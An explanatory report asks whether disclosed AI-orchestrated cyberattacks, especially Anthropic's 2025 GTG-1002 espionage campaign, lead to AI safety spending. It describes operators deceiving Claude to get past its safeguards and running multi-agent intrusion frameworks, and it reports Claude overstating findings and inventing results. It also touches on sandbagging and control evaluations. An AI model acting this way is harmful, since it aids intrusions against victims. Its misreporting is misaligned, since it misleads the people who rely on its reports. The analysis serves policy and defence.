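# Disclosed AI-orchestrated cyberattacks as a trigger for AI safety spending

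## What would it mean for a cyberattack to trigger safety spending?

An AI-orchestrated cyberattack is an intrusion in which AI agents plan and carry out most of the technical steps, while people choose the targets and approve the key decisions. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to work through many steps of a task with little or no human input. Since 2025, AI developers and security firms have published threat reports, or accounts of malicious use they detected, and some of these describe such attacks. The best known is Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign that relied heavily on its AI model Claude.

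Whether a disclosed AI-orchestrated cyberattack triggers AI safety spending depends on which kind of spending is meant and what counts as a trigger. The disclosure is evidence that AI systems can be dangerous, so governments, companies and philanthropists could reasonably be expected to spend more on AI safety in response. The US government's heavy spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001 is a partial precedent. An attack is more relevant to some kinds of AI safety work than to others. A power company can count faster software patching as AI safety spending because it protects against hackers who use AI agents. A research group can also count its studies of whether a model deceives its overseers, a problem that would exist even without hackers.

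### Misuse and misalignment

The most important distinction is between misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. An example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself departs from what its developer intended, as when a model gives confident answers that pass human checking even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. The paper's definition requires that a misaligned system cause harm "knowingly", but this term is broad enough to include a bias that training has left in the model, whether or not the model conceals anything. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends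 Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, and counts possible loss of control as a malfunction.

A model that helps a spy is misaligned in a loose sense, because it has defied its developer. But it did what its user asked, and the usual remedies are misuse defences, which are measures against harmful users and their attacks. If a criminal asks a model for code to break into a hospital's network, a classifier (a smaller program that scores requests for signs of harm) can block the request, and the developer can ban the account. The hospital's own patching and network security, which can stop the attack if the model does help, are also misuse defences.

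Alignment research is work on making models reliably act as intended and detecting when they do not. Shah and colleagues describe one such technique, amplified oversight, which does not involve an attacker. Two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers so that a human judge can catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that preventing misalignment and preventing misuse are in some tension, since an AI system that faithfully serves human goals can also serve people with terrible ones. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. Even if only part of their argument is right, money spent on alignment cannot simply be counted as money spent on preventing misuse, or vice versa.

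### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have long asked why some disasters change policy and others do not. John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or symbol that pushes a problem to the attention of government. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. Under his 1997 definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

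A threat report only partly fits this definition. Its publication is sudden enough, and officials and the public can learn of it at the same time. But the intrusion may be months old by then, and espionage leaves no visible damage. Much of what the report reveals is the possibility of worse to come, which Birkland's wording allows but which is hard to show on television.

Attention alone is also not enough to secure funding. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Kingdon's larger theory, in which three "streams" run through politics more or less independently: problems that officials recognise as theirs to solve, worked-out proposals, and political conditions (elections, interest groups and the public mood). Occasionally the three meet, and a policy window opens briefly. For spending, this means that a recognised problem, a proposal ready for funding and the political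 will to pay must all be present at once.

Having a proposal ready matters more than one might expect. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) discusses Kingdon's remark that focusing events need "accompaniments", meaning ideas already in circulation. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of September 11, and the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, while Congress enacted measures within its power, namely harsher penalties and more money for school security. DeLeo and colleagues add that many laws passed after disasters do little more than give existing institutions extra funds.

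This gives a reason to expect that AI-orchestrated attacks will lead to spending on misuse defences. Cybersecurity already has agencies, contractors and budget lines that can absorb money at once, and an attack is most obviously a cybersecurity problem. But the same theory also allows for spending on other kinds of safety work. Birkland found that September 11 opened the aviation debate to a wide range of older security ideas, rather than narrowing it to passenger screening and cockpit doors, the two weaknesses the hijackers had exploited. An alignment researcher with a costed proposal ready might similarly win funding after an attack that had little to do with alignment.

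Cyberattacks often open no window for new policy. In 2021 a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for six days, petrol ran short, and Congress and federal agencies responded with new laws and security requirements. Two years later, *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (Axios, 2023) noted that experts still could not say why this attack had such an effect when others had not. The scale of the petrol shortage may not explain it. *AI risks are here* (IAPP) describes a panel on which AI shocks might move governments, where a speaker observed that the biggest event does not always produce new regulation and pointed to timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues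 supports the point about combined shocks, finding that single events tend not to open windows but an accumulation of them may. A series of threat reports could therefore matter more than any one of them.

### Attacks, accidents, demonstrations and statements

Accidents, like attacks, can trigger spending. An AI accident would be a model doing damage with no attacker behind it, either because it is misaligned or because it makes a mistake. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.

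In a capability demonstration, a developer or tester shows what a model can do before anyone has used it to do harm. The leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new cyber capabilities of this kind raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

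The Singapore document is itself an example of the remaining kind, the expert statement. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it, and the Singaporean organisers convened them expressly to increase public and private investment in safety research.

These differences matter because people tell stories about who or what is to blame for an event. *Developing Causal Stories* sets out the political scientist Deborah Stone's scheme, which sorts such stories into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones. An attack is an intentional story with a culprit, so the obvious response is to spend on protection against attackers. When a model does damage unasked, there is no culprit to pursue, so attention is more likely to fall on the model and the company that built it. If this reasoning is right, attacks should favour spending on misuse defences and accidents should favour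 alignment research, even when they do equal harm. The effect of demonstrations is harder to predict. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is alarming both because attackers could use it and because it might one day act on its own.

### Four bins for the money

Spending that goes by the name of AI safety can be sorted by what it buys.

| Bin | What the money buys | What it protects against |
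|---|---|---|
| General cyber defence | Patching, network security and incident response at agencies, utilities and firms | Attackers, with or without AI |
| Developers' safeguards | Training models to refuse, classifiers, account bans, access for vetted users only, protection of model files from theft | Harmful users and thieves |
| Alignment research | Better oversight, study of models' inner workings, tests for deception | Models that act against their developers' and users' intentions |
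| Shared work | Model evaluation, monitoring, incident reporting, secure access for outside testers | Both misuse and misalignment |

The top two rows together are misuse defences. They need separate rows because different parties pay for them, and because general cyber defence is vast and would be large even without AI. A government that raises its cybersecurity budget after an AI-orchestrated attack may spend the money on much the same defences as before, such as firewalls.

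The research priorities that Casper and Mindermann set out divide along similar lines. Against cyber misuse, they want harder tests of offensive ability, tools that favour defenders, and faster patching. Against loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. The priorities that recur in every area include agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators, and shared reporting of incidents. The document also shows that incidents have influenced the research agenda, though it does not yet show an effect on budgets. The 2026 edition gives societal resilience (preparing institutions for failures and misuse) its own section because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was insufficient.

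There is a technical reason to group misuse and misalignment together. A model that lacks the skill to carry out a cyberattack cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative, so one test of ability informs both worries. Shah and colleagues describe a similar overlap in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the misuse version, testers pose as malicious users. In the misalignment version, which Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, testers prompt or retrain the model to try to cause harm, then see whether the safeguards hold.

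Careless sorting of this bin could produce almost any answer. Counting every evaluation grant as alignment research would make attacks appear to prompt a lot of alignment funding, and counting every one as misuse defence would make them appear to prompt none. It is safer to leave such money in the shared bin unless the funder has restricted it to a single purpose. For example, a programme that only measures whether models can write working attack code belongs with misuse defences, while one that studies whether models hide their abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, belongs with alignment research.

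### Five tests for a trigger

An event triggered some spending if, without the event, the money would have come later, in a smaller amount, or not at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so the claim has to rest on indirect evidence. Five tests are useful.

1. Timing: the decision to spend came after the event, and reasonably soon. Birkland's own studies look for effects within two years.
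2. Stated reason: the people who approved the money cited the event, in a bill, a budget request or a grant announcement.
3. New money: the funds were an addition to the budget. Money moved from another purpose fails this test, and so does a new duty that arrives without funds.
4. Recipient: the money went to an identifiable bin, so that one can tell what kind of safety it bought.
5. Persistence: the money was still there after attention had moved on. Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to waning interest as the costs of solving it become clear.

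It is too early to settle the last of these for the AI cases. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, so even Birkland's two-year period does not end until late 2027.

Timing is the easiest test to pass, but it proves little on its own. Orders for new American nuclear plants dwindled after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the industry's decline, which many people blame on the accident, had begun five years earlier. Birkland points to earlier work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by 1974.

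The trap is worse with AI because nearly everything is rising. Casper and Mindermann put revenue growth from frontier models at over 400% in a year. When a field grows that fast, most budget lines will be higher after any given date, whether or not anything happened on it. It is better to compare a budget line with related lines or with its own earlier trend. The possible triggers also came close together. The campaign became public in late 2025, Mythos Preview and the Singapore statement followed in 2026, and a budget passed in autumn 2026 might be partly a response to each.

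Stated reasons help show whether an attack led to spending, but people who have wanted the spending for years will cite whatever event is available. Legal terms can also make those reasons ambiguous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" both for harm from a catastrophic risk and for deceptive evasion by a model that has hurt nobody. An official who cites "safety incidents" to justify a budget may mean either.

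An attack can still trigger spending that was proposed before it happened. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The spill accounts for when the law passed, even though the ideas in it were older. Similarly, if a stalled request for AI safety money passed soon after an attack, with the attack cited and the sum increased, that would be evidence that the attack triggered the spending.

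## What happened in the 2025 espionage campaign, and how well is it established?

Three months before the espionage campaign became public, Anthropic disclosed a criminal case that resembled it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort its owners. Within a month, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as a ransomware gang would, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. A shorter summary, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), puts some of the demands above $500,000.

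The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including preferred methods. Within those instructions, Claude searched for weakly protected systems, collected passwords and decided which data to take. It also used the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic published simulations of the notes and files, made by its own staff, so outsiders cannot inspect the originals.

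Anthropic's descriptions of this case changed over time. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that in August Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when Anthropic reported a more autonomous case, it said humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the August operation. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation throughout while leaving the individual steps to a model. But words like "autonomous" are evidently imprecise, so it is more useful to ask which decisions people made and which the model made.

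### The espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed the larger case on 13 November 2025, in a short post and a full report that share the title *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Its staff had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September. They traced the activity to a group they named GTG-1002, which they judged with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

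Most of what has come out since then comes from two Anthropic employees. Klein gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath at a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said that most of the attempted intrusions failed, and that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the following ten days, its investigators banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The operators were using Claude through accounts, as any customer would, and had not broken into Anthropic itself.

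Anthropic trains Claude to refuse work of this kind, so the operators deceived it about their purpose. They had also built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, that handed tasks to several copies of Claude Code, tracked progress and collected the results. The work was then divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations to attack |
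| Surveying networks | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses, at several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested attack code, then used it | Approved the move from surveying to attack |
| Spreading through a network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of stolen passwords |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Made the final decision on what to take |
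| Keeping records | Documented each stage | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided between Claude and people. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting into the network, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. In both, the person's share of the total time is at most about 14%, based on the longest human time and the shortest machine time.

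These times don't include building the framework that made them possible. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button, but a person still had to review Claude's list of the target's systems before Claude began testing them. Klein said the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", and that it was significant because of how far one operator could scale up.

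According to Anthropic's post, humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". In the full report, operators begin "campaigns" by entering a target, and Claude keeps a separate record for each active campaign, which suggests that the figure applies to each target rather than to the whole operation. If so, an operation against 30 organisations could have involved well over 100 human decisions, although many attempts presumably failed before they needed all four to six.

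The investigators also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check every result Claude reported. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with reviews lasting 2 to 10 minutes. Either the checks were cursory, or the timings leave out some of the checking.

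### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

The most repeated claim about the case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's analysts inferred this figure from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and the patterns of use, without watching the operators themselves. They also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than the text it produced, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material itself rather than explaining things to a human.

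This is reasonable evidence that software was driving the activity, but weaker evidence for a particular percentage. Ordinary scanning programs also work faster than any person, without making decisions, and the framework handled some of the sequencing that might otherwise look like planning by Claude. The original post said Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day later, on 14 November, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, which weakened the speed evidence. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it still supports the general inference that software was driving the activity.

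It is also unclear what the percentage measures. In the full report it is the share of "tactical work", and in the post it is the share of the campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in his spoken testimony that it was the share of work that had previously required humans, and in his written testimony that it was the share of campaign tasks. These shares could differ a great deal. Scanning a thousand machines might count as one task or a thousand, and approving an attack is a single task whatever its importance. Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a 10-person team under one human manager. This estimate is consistent with the percentage but does not confirm it, because it comes from the same company and presumably the same logs.

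Anthropic acknowledges, when discussing rival developers' models, that it can see only how people use Claude. It therefore could not see anything the operators did outside Claude, such as writing the framework, studying the targets or reading the stolen files. Humans probably did more of the whole operation than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimates.

This makes little difference to whether the attack counts as AI-orchestrated, because even at 60%, agents would have carried out most of the technical steps. The figure matters more for judging how close attackers are to working without skilled people, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily for that purpose.

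### What Anthropic did not publish

Security researchers complained mainly about what Anthropic's report left out. Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the victims or the hacking tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained no actionable intelligence.

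Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but had similar concerns. She wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated beyond what standard tools could already do, and how reliable its output was. She argued that defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without prompts, code samples and details of failures.

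The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected harsher reactions. An offensive security specialist known as djnn thought the report "smells like bullshit" and pointed out that readers could verify very little of it. The article compares it with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier on a suspected Chinese group that used language models. Volexity did include technical indicators, and it was more cautious about the role of AI, warning that no single piece of evidence could prove that a group had used a language model. But Volexity had to infer the use of AI from outside, whereas Anthropic had its own model's logs.

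Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to release them publicly. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the complaint, because some outsiders had material they could check, and describing an invented campaign to them would have been risky. But everyone else still has to take the company's word, including most of the organisations that might want to search their own networks.

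Beaumont is right that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques, and Anthropic does not dispute this. The full report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Beaumont and Anthropic disagree about whether this makes the case unimportant. Anthropic thinks the case shows that a group can now run a large operation by having a model coordinate common tools. Beaumont's point does not refute this, but it does suggest that an organisation with good ordinary defences would have had a fair chance of stopping the attack, which is consistent with the number of intrusions that failed.

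### Was it China?

The public evidence that a state was behind the campaign is weaker than the public evidence for the misuse itself. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

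Working hours are weak evidence at best, because a contractor or criminal in the same time zone might keep them too, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The overlaps with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. China's Foreign Ministry accused the company of making the charge without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

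Some researchers also found the choice of tool strange. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to hack with agents would do better to build its own system, which no American company could monitor. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen in order to send Washington a message. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked drily why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

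Graham testified that the group used an American model because American models were the best, which he credited to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This explanation is simpler than Saade's, since spies often use whatever works. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which supports those restrictions, and Graham used the case in the same testimony to argue for keeping them.

### Anthropic's interest in the story

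Anthropic had other reasons to want attention for the case. It sells Claude to cybersecurity firms and other businesses, so a report that Claude can do the work of a hacking team is partly an advertisement for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had expressed alarm about the attack, that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun also had a stake in the dispute, since Meta had released powerful models for anyone to download.

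On the other hand, the disclosure embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that spies got past its safeguards, that it took up to two weeks to notice them, and that its model invented results. A purely promotional report would probably have left out the invented results. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its framing, such as the claim that the campaign marked a "fundamental shift" in how attackers use AI, than to doubt that the campaign took place. Anthropic said it had notified victims and authorities, any of whom could have contradicted it, and Graham repeated the main facts under oath.

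### What other organisations have accepted

Outside bodies have mostly accepted Anthropic's account without adding evidence of their own. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, added an entry titled *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. It attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is slightly more guarded than Anthropic's wording. The entry lists more than 20 techniques, but it cites a single source for all of them, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The entry shows only that specialists found the account credible enough to record.

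The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) also relied on Anthropic's findings and called the operation "partially autonomous". In a letter to the national cyber director, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) carefully attributed the facts to the company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* accepts the case as the start of a new era but notes that people monitored the agents' work.

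The August case has some official recognition too. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators about criminals who had used an AI tool to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One (2026) connects her remarks to an operation the previous August, and the list of victims closely matches Anthropic's. But the article calls the operation "China-run", which Anthropic never said. In Anthropic's simulated version of the criminal's instruction file, the user asks for replies in Russian.

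Retellings of the espionage campaign also often contain such slips, which tend to exaggerate its scale. Lee repeats the figure of thousands of requests per second in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, which he wrote for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS after the December hearing, a month after Anthropic had withdrawn that figure. He also describes about 30 American targets, whereas Graham's written testimony refers to foreign governments and global companies. The CyberScoop article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, and MITRE's summary can be read to mean that data left all 30, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of breaches. Officials who cite the campaign when they ask for money may therefore have a larger event in mind than the one Anthropic reported.

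Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since described similar campaigns, in which humans often supervised the work instead of doing it themselves. This makes the 2025 account more plausible, although both accounts come from the same company and concern the same model.

### What Anthropic changed

After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for that type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical indicators with partners. It responded similarly to the espionage campaign, banning the accounts, improving its classifiers for cyber misuse and widening what its detection systems look for. It also began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks early and working on new ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts, where a single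 account may show only a harmless-looking fragment.

All of these measures are developers' safeguards, so they count as misuse defences. The operators had succeeded by deceiving Claude, so Anthropic could have announced research on how a model can recognise what its work is for, which would have been closer to alignment. The full report mentions no such research and no change to Claude's training. It explicitly ties the new safeguards to the attack, which is good evidence that the attack prompted them. But Anthropic did not say what the safeguards cost, so it may have paid for them with new money or moved staff from other work.

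Anthropic argues that it should keep releasing models that can do this because defenders need the same abilities the attackers used. A network's owner can use a model to find weaknesses and then fix them. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case. The company advised security teams to try AI for detecting threats, assessing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive who testified alongside Graham, made a similar case to the House Committee on Homeland Security, saying that defenders far outnumber attackers but have to start using the same automation.

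The argument is plausible but incomplete. Defenders can inspect their own systems openly and at length, and they have no need to deceive the model. But they must also repair the weaknesses they find, and repairing one across thousands of old machines may take longer than finding it. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has repaired. So access to the same model does not guarantee that defenders gain as much as attackers do, and Anthropic's report measures neither gain.

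Graham raised a limit of these safeguards. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's model. If a group ran a comparable model on its own computers, no developer would be watching, and its targets might see nothing until the attack reached them. Better classifiers at Anthropic would not help those targets, who would have to depend on their own defences.

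## How common have AI-run intrusions become since?

More attacks involving AI agents followed the 2025 espionage campaign. By December 2026, Google, Microsoft and government agencies in Britain, Switzerland and Italy had reported some, and Anthropic had disclosed several more. The attackers ranged from suspected spies to a lone activist. The frequency of these attacks is harder to estimate, because the available counts include only those that someone noticed and wrote about.

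### Misuse of Claude

The largest sample comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out users Anthropic didn't catch, as well as banned accounts whose activity it didn't know in enough detail to match against MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques.

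Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, and about 65% used it to disguise their code or files. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to spread from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as the spies did in 2025.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and someone who built malware but never used it could still score highly. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Users' behaviour also changed less than their scores. The median user applied Claude to 16 techniques in both halves,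 and the shifts in particular techniques were between 6% and 12%. These shifts were mostly from preparation to work inside victims' networks, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size. Guru and colleagues also claim that more attackers are using AI. This may well be true, but a sample chosen in this way cannot establish it.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. The most extensive was an espionage operation with more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic judged the attacker's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and with public reporting that links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a group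 that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. The attacker stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft described one of the attacker's methods in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for this case.

Press coverage made this operation sound larger than it was, as it had with the 2025 campaign. CyberScoop reported in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the operation hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations the attacker had only studied or planned to attack.

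The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In another theft, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of them.

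Anthropic concluded from these cases that the way of working it documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, including states, criminals and individuals. But it chose the cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical misuse. Autonomous attacks will therefore be more common among them than in misuse generally. The cases show that all these kinds of attacker can now work this way, but not how many do.

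The spread is probably real, because attackers can now download for free the kind of framework that Klein called the hardest part of the 2025 operation to build. Security professionals publish these frameworks for testing their clients' defences. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counted 154 of these frameworks and found reports of 26 attacker groups using 14 of them. Seven of the frameworks were tied to confirmed breaches.

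According to Anthropic, people still mostly choose the targets in these operations, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. AI mainly makes attacks cheaper and faster, which makes more victims worth attacking.

### Evidence from other companies

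Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it has a stake in the story. Even a few reports from other companies are therefore valuable, especially when they rest on a different kind of evidence.

In May 2026, Google's analysts stopped a criminal group that planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, according to OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026). The group had used AI to find the flaw and turn it into a weapon. Six months later, Google made the boldest claim yet in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts believe they found the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The victims appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and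 education. Google named no group or state, but inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian.

The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed, which held their software and data stolen from victims. Analysts could read how the system worked, which is more reliable than guessing from the speed of an attack. But someone still had to build the system, pay for or steal access to the models, and set it running. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers called it a "pilot" in a comment in their files, so it may have been an early trial. Google also found that such tools are fast but leave plenty of traces, which for now makes them easier to catch.

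Microsoft was more cautious in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and they had compromised three more servers within 13 minutes. The hacked machines were communicating with an address that hosted the control page for CyberStrikeAI, one of the downloadable frameworks. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Microsoft's caveat that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. That division was also unclear in the 2025 case, although Anthropic had its model's logs.

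Microsoft also saw similar behavior in seven other intrusions. The victims included a government body, a national rail operator and a retailer, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). But Microsoft only suspects that those attackers used similar tools, and Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) adds that the company cannot definitively link the intrusions to one attacker.

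Smaller reports are consistent with this. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes the security firm TrendAI's analysis of three autonomous or AI-assisted campaigns, one of them against targets in Japan. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) covers a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50.

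Not every AI-run attack succeeds. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI-run attacks failed because they could not get past login checks. The attacker then stole data by hand using conventional methods. Western AI systems had refused to help, which is mild evidence that developers' safeguards make some difference, though in this case the refusals led the attacker to use a Chinese model.

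### Evidence from governments

In November 2026 several governments issued warnings. Markovic reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using a framework called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on 24 November. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

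Switzerland's agency of the same name confirmed the country's first cases on the same day. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* states that the attackers had succeeded in every case known to the agency. Two days later its director said in a broadcast interview, summarised in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The agency did not explain the difference, but it may have heard of another case. The same article describes a bulletin from Italy's incident response team, which had itself observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours.

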